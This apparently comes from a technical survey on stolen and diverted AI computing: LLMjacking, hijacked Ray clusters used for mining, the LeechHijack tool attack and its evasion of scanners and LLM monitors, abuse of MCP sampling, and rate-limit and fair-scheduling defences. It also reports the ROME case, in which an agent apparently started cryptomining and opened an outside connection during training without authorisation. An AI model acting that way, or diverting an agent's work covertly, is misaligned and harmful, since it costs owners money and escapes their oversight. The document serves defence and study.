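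Symantec's October 2026 report describes an agent that could also use one hijacked model to find others. *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense* (Markovic, 2026) reports that the agent's operators sent their full instructions to a honeypot, which they mistook for an unprotected model. The model was supposed to scan for targets, steal databases and passwords, and install cryptocurrency miners, working for up to 100,000 steps without human approval. The agent's targets included self-hosted models, gateways and MCP servers.

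Poireault (2026) notes in *Symantec Uncovers AI Agent Hijacking Models for Autonomous Attacks* that the honeypot did not run the commands. The instructions are therefore evidence of what the operators wanted, not of what the agent could achieve. A small open model might well lose track of the task long before 100,000 steps. Symantec found no new techniques in the tool. Its researchers worry more that it combines existing ones, so an operator with little skill can state a goal and leave the rest to the model.

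Attackers have reason to use someone else's model for this, because an agent that makes hundreds of calls per attack is expensive to run and a provider that notices the attack can ban the account. If the attacker uses a stolen key, any ban applies to the victim's account, and an exposed server may have no provider that could ban the attacker.

In November 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported a marked rise since September in attacks that use AI agents. It attributed the attacks' lower cost largely to available hacking tools "combined with cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers" (quoted by Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). This confirms that attackers buy resold access, but the NCSC didn't say how often. An attacker can also run an open model legally on a rented machine, so the statement can't be used to estimate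 how many attacks depend on LLMjacking.

### Signs that someone else is using a key

A sudden rise in spending is the most obvious sign of a stolen account. Morin (2026), in *LLMjacking*, argues that companies should send spending alerts to their security staff as well as the finance department. An agent stuck in a loop or reading padded tool results can also raise spending, but the source of the requests helps distinguish these cases from theft. A looping agent calls from the company's own servers with its usual software, while a thief usually calls from an unfamiliar address, often with different software and sometimes in a region the company has never used.

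Some signs of a stolen key appear before the spending does. The checking stage produces odd errors, such as those caused by requests with impossible settings, and Brucato recommends an alert for them. Honest developers make similar mistakes, so the alert is more useful for a key that has worked without errors for months. Thieves may also use a key to change account settings. Sysdig saw them turn on models the owner had never enabled and turn off prompt logging. An application that only sends questions to a model doesn't need to do either, so these changes are stronger evidence of theft than a high bill.

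Logs can have gaps that owners don't expect. Amazon's basic log records calls to a model but not the prompts or answers, which the owner has to record separately. Attackers were using a new Amazon method for calling models within 30 days of its introduction, according to Sysdig. The new calls appeared in the log under a different name, so an alert that watched only for the old name would have missed them.

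A thief could avoid notice by spreading requests over many stolen keys and keeping each key's use low. The burst of 61,000 requests suggests that at least some thieves don't do this. The owner may cancel a stolen key at any moment, so a thief may prefer to use it heavily while it still works. Alerts on sudden spikes would catch heavy use but could miss a thief who keeps each key's use low.

On a self-hosted server, the requests can reveal misuse. Zenity Labs recommends looking for very long lists of tools, example keys, and requests for models that the server doesn't have. These checks are easy because an agent resends its instructions with each call. However, as Clark points out, people who leave a server open by accident are unlikely to be reading its logs. They may notice only that the machine is busy.

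### What logins, narrow permissions and short-lived keys prevent

The best protection for an open server is to stop strangers from reaching it. If only one person uses the model on one computer, the owner can keep Ollama's default setting and needs no login. If several people need access, the owner can put the server on a private network behind a program that checks logins. This prevents the kind of theft Clark describes, which relied on a server that accepted requests from anyone. Individual logins also show who is using the model, which a shared key cannot do. But staff then have to sign in, and someone has to update scripts that used to connect without a login.

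A public chatbot can't easily require a login without driving visitors away. Cohen and Fogel found that attackers also target these chatbots, and they recommend usage limits for services that must stay open. Such limits make a chatbot less attractive to resellers but also restrict honest visitors who ask many questions.

Narrow permissions limit what a thief can do with a key. In Brucato's worst case, restricting the key to one region would have cut the maximum loss from $46,080 to $11,520 a day. A key that can call only one cheap model, and can't enable others or change the logs, is worth even less to a reseller. A Maps key restricted to Maps would not have worked for Gemini. But a thief can still use whatever the key allows, and agents that do more varied work need keys that allow more. Kaspersky recommends separate keys for the model and for MCP tools, so that a thief who gets one doesn't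 also get the other.

Short-lived keys give a thief less time to use them. At the worst-case rate, a key that expires after an hour costs its owner at most $1,920, while a permanent key stolen on Friday evening and cancelled two days later could cost $92,160. Short lifetimes also make resale harder. The operation Cohen and Fogel describe took hours to check a newly found server. If stolen keys take as long to reach a customer, a one-hour key would expire before anyone could buy it.

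Expiry doesn't help much if the attacker still controls the machine that requests new keys. In Sysdig's first case, the attackers entered through a flawed web application. If that application had used hourly keys, the attackers could probably have collected a new one every hour until someone fixed the flaw. Short-lived keys work better when only the key has leaked, for example in published code or an agent's output. They also add a point of failure, because an agent that works overnight has to renew its key many times and stops if the renewal service is down.

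A hard spending cap limits the loss from a valid, unexpired key more directly than any of these measures. But a thief can still use up the allowance and leave the owner without service, so the owner also has to find and cancel the stolen key.

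## Hijacked machines, hijacked agents and unauthorised mining

A spending cap on a model account does not stop an intruder from running their own programs on the company's machines. AI machines attract such intruders because their powerful processors can mine cryptocurrency, which means running repetitive calculations that earn digital money. Mining earns money directly, whereas someone who steals model access has to find a use or a buyer for it. Computing power can also be diverted without an intruder. A malicious tool can get an agent to work for somebody else, and in one case an agent appears to have started mining during its own training.

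### Miners on open Ray clusters

Ray is an open-source framework that runs users' AI work, such as training a model, across a group of machines called a cluster. Until late 2025 Ray had no login of its own, so anyone who could reach a cluster's control page over the network could run any program on that cluster.

In March 2024, Oligo Security reported that attackers had taken over hundreds of clusters in a campaign it named ShadowRay. Most of the clusters it identified already had miners or remote-control programs on them. The oldest intrusion dated from 5 September 2023. One attacker ranked 148th of 3,216 members in a mining pool, a group that shares work and payouts.

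Oligo estimated that the affected machines and computing power could be worth almost a billion dollars, which is the value of the equipment rather than the owners' losses. At $858,480 per machine per year, the highest price Oligo quotes for Amazon's cloud, a billion dollars would rent about 1,165 machines for a year. Some machines also held database passwords and OpenAI account keys that the intruders could take, so a hijacked cluster can also lead to LLMjacking.

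Lumelsky and Elbaz (2025), in *ShadowRay 2.0*, describe a second campaign, by different attackers, that Oligo discovered in November 2025. The attackers' program counted a cluster's processors and took about 60% of them, which left enough for the owner's work to continue. It gave its miners the names of ordinary system services and encrypted their traffic to resemble web browsing. On one cluster, 23.9 GB of GPU memory was in use while Ray's dashboard showed no GPU activity.

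Other parts of the operation were much less discreet, running several compromised clusters at 99% of their processor capacity. Rival groups also fought over the same machines, using scripts that killed competing miners and sometimes the owners' programs. Some scripts looked for any process using more than a quarter of the processor, which a legitimate training job could easily do, so competition between hijackers can cause an outage.

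The largest cluster described had more than a thousand machines and would cost over $3 million a year to rent, or about $8,200 a day. If attackers used 60% of it, they took computing worth about $4,900 a day. As with an open model server, the theft might not have shown up on the owner's bill.

GitLab, where the attackers stored their programs, removed their account on 5 November. The attackers moved to GitHub within days, and when GitHub blocked them on 17 November, they opened a new account within two hours. Takedowns interrupt the supply of new malware but leave the clusters open to attack.

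Lumelsky and Elbaz of Oligo report more than 230,000 Ray servers exposed to the internet, up from a few thousand in 2024. The figure includes some honeypots, and attackers have not necessarily taken over the exposed servers. Oligo sells protection against these attacks, so it has a commercial interest in reporting a large number.

### A flaw or a design choice?

Researchers reported the missing login in 2023 along with four other problems. Anyscale, the company that develops Ray, fixed the other four. It argued in its *Update on Ray CVEs* (2023) that the missing login was neither a vulnerability nor a bug, because Ray's purpose is to run the code its users send, so owners have to keep strangers off its network. Anyscale also worried that users would rely on a built-in login and neglect to protect the network, but it promised to add a login as an extra layer of protection.

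Oligo replied that many users had never heard of the problem, and that common deployment templates made the control page reachable from any network. The flaw was rated 9.8 out of 10 for severity, but its catalogue entry was labelled "disputed", and many security scanners skip such entries. NVD's *CVE-2023-48022 Detail* (2023) still carries the label.

Both sides agreed on what a stranger could do with an open cluster but disagreed about who should have to prevent it. Anyscale's argument works for a company with a well-run private network, but the number of exposed servers suggests that many owners did not have one. Requiring a login by default would have protected those owners, whether or not the lack of one counted as a flaw.

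Anyscale announced a login for Ray three days after Oligo's second report. Saglam (2025), in *Introducing Token-Based Authentication for Ray*, wrote that it would be on by default, but in version 2.52.0 it was off by default. The security company VulnCheck registered the off-by-default setting as a new vulnerability. The CVE programme rejected the entry within a week because the setting was not a flaw under Anyscale's own security model and the entry overlapped with the earlier one (NVD, *CVE-2025-34351*, 2025).

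According to Ray's current documentation, version 2.59 turns the login on by default for clusters on a single computer, and version 2.61 does so for all clusters. Every machine and program that connects needs the same secret, so an upgrade can lock out a team's own scripts until someone distributes the secret. The secret never expires, which helps anyone who steals it. Clusters that run older versions stay open unless their owners secure them.

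### Mining on an AI gateway

Mining programs also run on machines that do little AI computing themselves. On 12 June 2026, the security company Darktrace saw a server on Amazon's cloud repeatedly contact known mining systems after downloading XMRig, a common mining program, according to Expert Insights' *Amazon Bedrock AI Gateway Compromised By Cryptomining Malware* (2026). The server, called LiteLLM-Proxy, ran the LiteLLM gateway. SiliconANGLE's *Darktrace finds AI gateway with Amazon Bedrock access hijacked for cryptomining* (2026) notes that the server had permission to use Amazon Bedrock, a service that provides hosted AI models.

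Mining was probably not the most profitable use of this server. A gateway doesn't need a powerful processor, but its permissions could have given the intruders access to expensive models. The intruders may have used a program that installs miners on any machine it can enter. Symantec's agent, described earlier, also had instructions to install miners.

Other attackers look for more than processor time. eSecurity Planet's *Wiz Finds Active LiteLLM and MCP Attacks Targeting AI Infrastructure* (2026) reports on a 90-day honeypot study by the security company Wiz, in which attacks on LiteLLM, MCP servers and similar services included mining and credential theft. An owner who finds a miner on a gateway should therefore remove it, replace the gateway's keys and check its model use.

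### LeechHijack: a tool that borrows the agent

A miner has to run on the victim's machine, but Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LeechHijack*, built a tool that gets an agent to answer the attacker's questions at the expense of the agent's owner. The attacker receives the answers and can use or sell them, unlike in tool attacks that only waste resources.

The tool first does what the agent asked and stores the correct result. It then fetches a question from the attacker's server and returns it to the agent instead of the result. The agent treats the question as part of its task, works out an answer, and usually calls the tool again with the answer. The tool sends the answer to the attacker and returns the stored result, so the agent can finish the user's task.

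The tool needs no permissions beyond those it normally has. It can activate after a certain number of calls, when certain words appear, or when the agent uses a particular function. An attacker could keep it harmless until many people had installed it. If the tool runs on the attacker's server, its users could not see that its code had changed.

#### Success rate and added cost

Zhang and colleagues tested four models, including DeepSeek-V3.1 and GPT-4o, on research questions and graduate-level science problems. The attacker's questions came from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

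The abstract reports an average success rate of 77.25%, but this covers only DeepSeek and is the share of the attacker's questions it answered correctly, averaged over three agent setups. DeepSeek's developers report 87.1% on the same test without an agent. Across all four models in one setup, the share averaged 63%, ranging from 44% for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 76% for GPT-4o. A wrong answer counts as a failed attack even though the victim has paid for it, so these figures probably understate how often agents did some work for the attacker.

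One extra question used, on average, 18.62% as many tokens as an ordinary request, generally more than 6,000. The effect on the whole session varied much more, with average token use falling by as much as 10% or rising by as much as 53%, depending on the model, the setup and the set of tasks. It could fall because the interruption sometimes led the agent to finish the user's task by a shorter route. These changes equal an amplification factor of about 0.9 to 1.5, far below the factors of attacks designed to waste tokens.

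Most of the extra tokens were history that the model reread, which is useless to the attacker. At Claude Fable 5.2 prices, 6,000 tokens of fresh input cost about 5 cents. Buying the same answer directly would cost the attacker about 0.6 cents, assuming for illustration 200 input tokens and 100 output tokens. Ten thousand diverted questions would then cost the victims $480 and save the attacker $56. Stealing a single key would probably be more profitable unless a tool became very popular.

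In tests with the Pydantic-AI framework, the agent's accuracy fell by 7 to 25 percentage points in six of seven groups of tasks. The researchers' conclusion that the attack leaves the agent's own work unharmed therefore doesn't hold for every setup they tested.

#### Why scanners missed it

Two programs that inspect MCP tools for security problems failed to detect the attack. One gave a single warning, about ordinary mathematical symbols in a calculator's description. The other produced the same 13 warnings for the malicious tool as for the harmless original.

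Zhang and colleagues then had a language model read the full record of each task and judge whether it showed a hidden attack through a tool. The model caught 61% of hijacked tasks on average and wrongly flagged about 5% of harmless ones. It caught 96% in one setup but only about 40% with OWL, an agent system that produces more complicated records.

A 5% false alarm rate is a serious problem when attacks are rare. If 100 of 10,000 tasks were hijacked, the model would catch about 61 of them and raise about 485 false alarms, so only one alarm in nine would be real. When asked instead whether the agent had strayed from its task and wasted resources, the model caught nearly every attack but also flagged 81% of harmless tasks. Each check also costs money, since reading a 20,000-token record uses over three times as many tokens as the attacker took with one 6,000-token question.

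### Sampling: when a server asks for the host's model

A tool server can sometimes use its host's model openly, through an MCP feature called sampling. The server asks the host to run a prompt through the host's own model and send back the answer. A server that summarises documents can use sampling to work without its own model account, and the host's owner pays for the tokens.

A dishonest server could use sampling to answer its other customers' questions or write spam. If it sent one request a minute, each with 1,000 input tokens and 4,000 output tokens, the requests would cost 16.8 cents each at Claude Fable 5.2 prices, or about $242 a day in total. This method is more efficient for a thief than LeechHijack because the server gets a complete answer to its own prompt without the wasted rereading.

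A server could also send so many requests that the host has no capacity left for its user. *MCP-DPT* (2026), a classification of attacks on MCP, places this type of threat under client-side denial of service, in which a server exhausts its client with malicious or malformed protocol messages.

Sampling is easier to control than LeechHijack because each request is separate from the agent's work. The host can record which server sent the request, count its tokens, show it to the user or refuse it. Asking users to approve every request would soon annoy them, and many would probably approve requests without reading them. A host could instead disable sampling for servers that don't need it and set a low limit on each of the others. Legitimate servers that rely heavily on sampling would then need their own model accounts.

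Owners can't count on tool servers to limit resource use. *Persistent Billable State* examined 95 randomly chosen public repositories of MCP server and connection software and found a working limit in only 17, and only one of those limited cost.

### ROME: mining during training

*Let It Flow* (2025), a report by the developers of the agent model ROME, describes a case in which the agent seems to have started the mining. The developers trained ROME partly by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks in sandboxes and a program rewards it for good results.

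The firewall on Alibaba's cloud raised alerts about the training servers after logging traffic typical of cryptocurrency mining and attempts to reach internal systems. The team first suspected an intruder or a misconfigured network, but the alerts recurred at irregular times over several training runs.

The team then compared the times of the alerts with its training records. The suspicious traffic consistently coincided with particular task attempts in which the agent was calling tools and running code. The logs showed that the agent had started the relevant calls itself. In one attempt, it opened a connection that could have given an outsider access to the machine. The team also reports that the agent used GPUs for mining. None of this was requested or needed for any task.

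The team inferred from these records that an agent can develop harmful behaviour spontaneously during reinforcement learning. It calls the mining an "instrumental" side effect, a term that usually means a step towards some other goal, but it doesn't identify a goal that mining would have served.

The team responded by collecting examples of unsafe behaviour and building a system that hid temptations and malicious instructions in otherwise ordinary tasks. The team then produced solutions that avoided these dangers and used them in later training. The account of the incident does not report how often the behaviour occurred before and after this change, so it is unclear whether the training worked.

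#### What outsiders cannot establish

The matching times are good evidence that the agent's tool calls produced the traffic, but they don't show why the agent made those calls. If a task's files or a downloaded package contained a hidden miner or a planted instruction, the agent's own call would still have started the mining, and the logs could look much like those of an agent that chose to mine.

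ROME may also have learned mining commands from its training data, which drew on more than 20,000 code repositories and on terminal sessions from developer forums. It could have discovered mining by trial and error, but the team says mining did not help with the tasks, so it is hard to see why the rewards would have encouraged it.

To tell these explanations apart, outsiders would need to know what the agent read just before its first mining command and who owned the account that received the coins. Rerunning the same tasks in an isolated copy of the system would also help. The team published no raw logs, incident count or estimate of the GPU time used. The case is therefore credible evidence that an agent can start unauthorised mining, but weak evidence that reinforcement learning caused it.

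### Signs of diverted computing

Each kind of diversion leaves different traces, so no single monitor can catch them all.

| Diversion | Processor use | Outbound traffic | Model tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intruder's miner | High and often steady, though the miner may stay below a limit | Repeated contact with mining servers, possibly encrypted | No direct change |
| LeechHijack | Within the normal range | Brief, and hidden from the owner if the tool runs elsewhere | Several thousand extra per question, though the session total may fall |
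| Abuse of MCP sampling | Little change on the host | Answers sent to a server the owner has approved | Extra requests that the host can link to one server |
| Mining started by an agent | Similar to an intruder's miner | Similar to an intruder's miner, but at the same time as tool calls | Only the tokens needed to write the commands |

High GPU use is a weak sign of hijacking by itself, because training a model also keeps GPUs busy. A mismatch between actual and reported GPU use is more useful. In the second ShadowRay campaign, the hardware showed nearly 24 GB of memory in use while Ray's dashboard showed idle GPUs. Owners should therefore compare hardware measurements with the list of jobs that are supposed to be running. ROME's developers note that many GPUs are mostly idle while the last few slow tasks in a batch finish, so heavy use at such times would be suspicious.

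Outbound traffic revealed the mining in both the Darktrace and ROME cases. Checking traffic against a list of known mining servers catches attackers who connect to them directly, but not those who go through an unknown address. Owners can block unknown mining servers too by allowing connections only to approved addresses. This works much better for a model server, which rarely needs to connect to new addresses, than for an agent that has to browse the web or download software.

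Token counts don't reveal mining, and they are an unreliable way to detect LeechHijack in any single task. With browser tools, the attacker could divert the agent up to eight times in a row before token use left its normal range. A company with many similar tasks could compare average token use with and without a suspect tool. If tasks used 50,000 tokens on average, with a standard deviation of the same size, an extra 6,000 tokens per task would start to stand out after about 550 tasks with the tool and 550 without it. Checking what the agent sends to the tool may be quicker, since a calculator, for example, should not receive the answer to a history question.

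An intruder's miner and an agent's miner can look identical in firewall logs, but they need different remedies. The owner has to shut an intruder out and replace any exposed keys, whereas reinstalling the machine may not stop an agent from mining again. ROME's developers could tell the difference only after matching two sets of records by time. If the host labels every process and connection with the tool call that started it, the owner can check whether the agent is responsible as soon as an alert arrives. The labels take up log space and must be stored where neither the agent nor an intruder can change them.

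## Rate limits and fair scheduling

A rate limit caps use per unit of time, so it restricts overuse from the start, regardless of who is responsible or why, whereas logs and alerts reveal overuse only after it has begun. But requests to a language model vary so much in size that a limit on the wrong quantity can block honest users while letting an attacker through.

### The token bucket and its alternatives

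Anthropic's *Rate limits* says the company enforces its limits with a token bucket, as suggested earlier for web crawlers. The bucket holds up to b units and refills at r units a second. A unit can be one request or one token of text. Each request removes the units it uses, and if too few are left, the server refuses the request or makes it wait.

Suppose a rate limiter's bucket holds up to 10 units and refills at one a second, and each request uses one unit. A client that has been idle sends 8 requests at once. All pass, leaving 2 units. Three seconds later the bucket holds 5. If the client then sends 6 requests, the server accepts five and refuses the sixth, which would succeed a second later.

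In any period of t seconds,

units that pass ≤ b + r·t

because the bucket holds at most b units at the start and gains at most r·t during the period. With these numbers, at most 70 requests can pass in a minute and 3,610 in an hour. The burst of 10 matters over a minute but hardly at all over an hour. A larger bucket is therefore convenient for honest users who work in bursts, though the server must cope if many clients empty their buckets at the same moment.

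A fixed window is simpler, and Microsoft uses one for the token limits on the OpenAI models it hosts. It adds up the estimated tokens of all requests and resets the total every minute. A client can use its whole allowance just before the reset and again just after it, so a limit of 100,000 tokens a minute can let through 200,000 within a couple of seconds. Microsoft reduces this problem for request limits by checking over shorter periods, typically 1 or 10 seconds. With one-second checks, a limit of 600 requests a minute allows 10 per check, so a client can send at most 20 in a burst across a reset, instead of 1,200.

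A sliding window counts use over the most recent period, so it has no reset to exploit. Google uses one to limit spending on its Gemini models. The limit on the lowest paid tier is $10 in any 10 minutes, although whether it applies to an account depends on billing history. The server has to store the time of each charge, whereas a token bucket needs only its current level and the time of its last update.

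When a client exceeds a limit, the server normally replies with error code 429, "Too Many Requests". The reply often includes how many seconds the client should wait before trying again.

### Why a limit on requests is not enough

A limit of 60 requests a minute still admits 3 million output tokens a minute if each answer runs to 50,000 tokens, which would cost $120 at Claude Fable 5.2 prices. A limit of 100,000 output tokens a minute would admit only two such requests, at a cost of $4, but would let another user send 200 requests with 500-token answers. ThinkTrap, described earlier, crippled a small server with ten requests a minute.

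Providers therefore limit tokens as well. For its Claude Fable 5 models, Anthropic's lowest standard tier allows 4,000 requests and 100,000 output tokens a minute. A client that sent all 4,000 requests would have only 25 output tokens for each, so the token limit comes first in nearly any real use. One of the two ways to reach models on Amazon Bedrock has no published limit on requests at all, only on tokens, according to AWS's *Quotas for the bedrock-mantle endpoint*. (AWS is Amazon's cloud business.)

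Request limits are still useful because a server has to receive, check and log even a tiny request. But they can also restrict people who use little computing. OpenAI gives the example of a client limited to 20 requests and 150,000 tokens a minute. Twenty requests of 100 tokens each would reach the request limit after using only 2,000 tokens.

### Charging for an answer of unknown length

A server has to admit or reject a request before the length of the answer is known. It can reserve the maximum number of tokens and return the ones the request doesn't use, or it can count each token against the limit as the model produces it.

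The server needs an upper limit on the answer's length to reserve the maximum, and clients usually set this limit with the max_tokens parameter. AWS's *How tokens are counted in Amazon Bedrock* gives an example with 4,000 countable input tokens, a maximum of 32,000 output tokens and an actual answer of 1,000. AWS deducts 36,000 tokens from the customer's quota at the start and adjusts the figure later. With a maximum of 1,250, it would deduct only 5,250. With a quota of 200,000 tokens a minute, the customer could start 5 requests at once under the first setting and 38 under the second. An honest user who sets a generous maximum therefore loses most of their capacity until the answers finish.

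This reservation still does not cover the worst case. For the models in the example, AWS counts each output token as five when it calculates final usage, but not when it makes the reservation. If all five requests ran to 32,000 output tokens, each would finally count as 4,000 + 5 × 32,000 = 164,000 tokens, for a total of 820,000, four times the quota. AWS updates its count while the answers are being generated, which holds back later requests, but these five have already started.

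Anthropic instead counts output tokens as the model produces them and ignores max_tokens, so setting a high maximum doesn't use up the limit. However, a client can then start many requests before any of them has produced much output. If a server admitted 100 requests in a burst and let them all run to 32,000 tokens, they would produce 3.2 million tokens against a limit of 100,000. The server can prevent this by stopping answers midway. Amazon's second endpoint does this when the output limit runs out, and returns the unfinished text. This contains the load, but an honest user may lose the end of a long answer because a colleague's requests used up the limit.

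Some systems separate planning from admission. *Prediction-Assisted Pricing and Admission* argues that planning only for the worst case is needlessly conservative, so its controller chooses what to offer based on expected use, while a separate meter handles reservations.

In that 2026 paper, each offer combines a model, a cap on output tokens and a price, so a customer who needs only short answers could accept a lower cap. *Agent libOS* (2026) describes an agent runtime that reserves the configured maximum before each model call and later replaces it with the measured use. If the call definitely never started, the runtime releases the reservation. If the outcome is unclear and no better measurement exists, it charges the maximum.

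A server could also reserve capacity for the predicted length of each answer, but an attacker might then write prompts that lead the server to predict short answers when the real ones are long. *Jumping the Line* evaluates two countermeasures for schedulers that rely on predictions. One sets a minimum predicted length, and the other uses broad length groups instead of exact predictions. Both reduce the benefit of a misleadingly low prediction, but they also make it harder for the scheduler to recognise requests that really are short.

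### How the main providers count tokens

The same traffic can use up very different shares of an allowance, depending on the provider.

| Provider | Input | Output | Input read from a cache | Who shares the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Estimated at the start, then corrected | Separate limit, counted as produced | Free by default | Organisation |
| OpenAI | Estimated from the request's length | Counts the larger of max_tokens and the input estimate | No exemption listed | Organisation and project |
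| Microsoft (OpenAI models) | Estimated on arrival | max_tokens added on arrival | No exemption listed | Deployment |
| Google (Gemini) | Counted | Not in the token limit | No exemption listed | Project |
| AWS (first Bedrock endpoint) | Counted | max_tokens reserved, then actual output times a weight | Free | Account |

Google's token limit covers only input, so a short prompt that draws a very long answer barely counts toward it. Google has to rely on its request and spending limits to contain such prompts. AWS, by contrast, counts each output token as 10 tokens for several recent Claude models and as 15 for version 4.8, although Anthropic charges only five times as much for output tokens as for input tokens.

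Agents benefit when cached input doesn't count toward the input limit. In the earlier example of twenty calls, only 97,000 of the 990,000 input tokens were new, and with perfect caching Anthropic would count only those. A looping agent benefits just as much, so it can read about ten times as much text before the limit stops it. Cached text takes little compute to process but still takes up memory, so a provider might reasonably count it at a reduced rate. As of August 2025, Anthropic counted each cached token as a tenth of an ordinary one in its Priority Tier, which offers customers preferential service.

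### The Virtual Token Counter

A rate limit can leave GPUs idle by rejecting requests that the server has capacity to handle. Sheng, Cao and colleagues measured the lost throughput in *Fairness in Serving Large Language Models* (OSDI 2024). They replayed ten minutes of chatbot traffic from 27 clients on one GPU. With a limit of five requests a minute per client, the server processed 340 tokens a second, compared with about 779 without a limit. Raising the limit to 30 brought throughput back to 747, but heavy clients again delayed everyone else.

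Their alternative, the Virtual Token Counter (VTC), changes the order in which the server admits requests. It works as follows:

1. Each client has a counter, which starts at zero.
2. When the batch has room, the server takes the oldest waiting request from the client with the lowest counter and adds the cost of its input to that counter.
3. After every decoding step, the server adds the cost of each new output token to the counter of the client who receives it.
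4. When a client with nothing waiting sends a new request, the server raises that client's counter to at least the lowest counter among the clients already waiting.

The fourth step stops clients from building up priority while idle. If two waiting clients have counters of 5,000 and 3,000, a newcomer starts at 3,000. Without this step, a client could stay away all night and then monopolise the server in the morning until its counter caught up.

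The scheduler doesn't need to know how long an answer will be, because it charges for output as it appears. But it may admit several long requests from one client before their cost shows up in the counter. Sheng and colleagues prove a limit on the resulting unfairness. If two clients f and g both have requests waiting throughout some period, the service W they receive differs by at most

|W_f − W_g| ≤ 2 × max(w_p × L, w_q × M)

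Here w_p and w_q are the weights of an input and an output token, L is the longest permitted input, and M is the number of tokens that fit in the running batch. With weights of 1 and 2 and room for 10,000 tokens, as in the replayed traffic, the largest possible difference is 40,000 weighted tokens. That is about half a minute of the server's work, and it does not grow with the time the clients spend competing.

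In another test, one client kept to 30 requests a minute while a second steadily increased its rate beyond its share. The first client's response time hardly changed. The method added only about 100 lines of code to an existing serving program. An operator can also charge a client more for twice the weight, which gives it twice the service.

The Virtual Token Counter (VTC) scheduler protects customers from each other but not the owner from a large bill, because a lone attacker can use all of an otherwise idle server. The version that Sheng and colleagues tested also doesn't interrupt running requests, so new requests may have to wait until long answers finish and free up memory.

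### Fairness for agents that make many calls

An agent can wait in the queue once for every model call. Chang and colleagues measured an average of 14 calls per task. At that average, a 10-second wait per call adds 140 seconds to the task, compared with 10 seconds for someone who asks a single question. Users with equal token counts can also use the hardware unequally. *Equinox* (2025) addresses this with separate counters for users' experience and for resources.

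Yang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Justitia*, measure how much memory a request occupies and for how long:

cost = p·d + d²/2

where p is the number of input tokens and d the number of output tokens. With 1,000 input tokens, an answer of 1,000 tokens costs 1.5 million units and one of 10,000 tokens costs 60 million. The answer is ten times as long but occupies 40 times as much memory over time.

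Justitia works out the order in which agents would finish if they all shared the server equally, then serves them in that order, giving each as much of the server as it can use. When two agents that merge documents arrived together, this cut their average completion time from 210 to 166 seconds without delaying either. In a test with 300 agents, the average was 57.5% lower than with VTC. 92% of the agents finished at least as early as with VTC, and the worst delay was 26%. The method has to predict how much of the server's capacity each agent will use in total from its type and input, so an attacker might be able to make a large job look small. Yang and colleagues found that random prediction errors did little harm, but they did not test deliberate ones.

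Switching between clients can also push their histories out of the cache. *Locality-aware Fair Scheduling in LLM Serving* (2025) tests this with four clients, two of which at first send too many requests. A scheduler that favoured cached text gave those two most of the service. VTC protected the other two but made the heavy clients wait up to 80 seconds. The paper's own scheduler also protected the other two, and it promptly served the heavy client that returned to a normal rate midway.

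*SAGA* schedules whole agent workflows and infers their structure from the pattern of requests when the agent's framework does not supply it. The most recent proposal, *Towards Fair Resource Sharing in Agentic LLM Serving* (Lee, Hu and colleagues, 2026), avoids predicting future work. It measures an agent's slowdown, which is the time the agent spends waiting and running on a shared server divided by the time its work would take alone, and compares this with the slowdown under equal sharing. If four agents compete for one GPU and a one-minute job takes four minutes, the agent has received exactly its fair share.

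The Duru system serves the agents that are furthest behind and can exceed its normal memory budget to admit one that has waited too long. Compared with an existing system that limits admission by memory use, Duru reduced the slowdown of the worst-affected 1% of agents by an average of 44.4% across 15 combinations of model, workload and hardware. Its throughput was between 92% and 127% of the other system's. In one combination, fairness got worse because long inputs slowed the answers being generated at the same time.

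Duru gives each top-level agent and its helpers one equal share of capacity. An attacker therefore gains nothing by creating more helpers, but would get ten shares by starting ten separate tasks. An operator could add a rule that divides capacity among customers first and then among each customer's agents. The experiments used recorded traffic from ordinary coding agents, so they do not show how Duru would perform against an attacker.

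### Many accounts, each below its limit

Every per-customer limit depends on knowing which accounts belong to the same customer. Suppose an attacker and nine honest users share a server under a fair scheduler, and all of them always have requests waiting. With one account, the attacker gets 10% of the server. With 91 accounts, the attacker gets 91%, and each honest user's share falls from 10% to 1%. No account exceeds its share or behaves unusually. The extra accounts also weaken Sheng and colleagues' guarantee on waiting time, because the longest possible wait grows with the number of clients.

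Attackers can get around a per-account rate limit by using many accounts. If the limit is 100,000 output tokens a minute, fifty accounts that each produce 90,000 stay under it but produce 4.5 million together. There seem to be no public measurements of how often attackers use many accounts against model providers, so it is hard to say how well the existing defences work.

Providers mostly respond by making useful accounts slow and expensive to obtain. Anthropic may start new customers below its standard limits, partly to prevent fraud, and raises the limits as customers build a history. Google's second paid tier requires $100 in payments and three days since the first payment, so 50 such accounts would require $5,000 in payments. AWS's *Quotas for Amazon Bedrock* lists payment history and fraudulent usage among the factors that can change an account's default quota. A young company that suddenly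 succeeds may hit these starting limits just when it needs more capacity.

Checking identity documents or payment cards makes extra accounts harder to create, but it also excludes some legitimate users and requires the provider to hold more personal data. These checks do little against a thief who uses a stolen key, because the thief gets the benefit of the victim's good record and high limits.

### When the limit itself causes the outage

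Anthropic, OpenAI and Google apply rate limits to groups of API keys rather than to each key. This stops a customer from multiplying their allowance by creating more keys, but it also lets one user exhaust the allowance for everyone who shares it.

Suppose a company's public chatbot and its internal coding agents share a limit of 100,000 output tokens a minute. A visitor who gets two 50,000-token answers a minute out of the chatbot uses up the whole limit. The coding agents then receive 429 errors, although the provider's servers have plenty of capacity and would be far harder to overload. The attack costs the company $4 a minute at Claude Fable 5.2 prices and may cost the visitor nothing.

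The company can contain this by giving the chatbot a separate, lower limit. Anthropic lets customers do so with workspaces, which are subdivisions of an account. In its example, an organisation with 40,000 input tokens a minute restricts one workspace to 30,000. This always leaves at least 10,000 for the other workspaces, which can also use whatever the first one doesn't. The protection works only if someone restricts the risky workspace, and two workspaces with limits of 30,000 each could still exhaust the organisation's 40,000 between them.

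The company also needs to limit each user of its chatbot, because the provider usually can't tell those users apart. It can give each user a separate key or login and count their tokens itself. Firebase's *Rate limits and quotas* describes a Google service that offers app developers such per-user limits. OpenAI advises developers to set a daily, weekly or monthly limit for each user, and to block or review anyone who exceeds it. A limit of 2,000 tokens a minute would stop the visitor in the example, but it would also cut off an honest user who wants a long report. Even with that limit, 50 accounts together could still use up the allowance.

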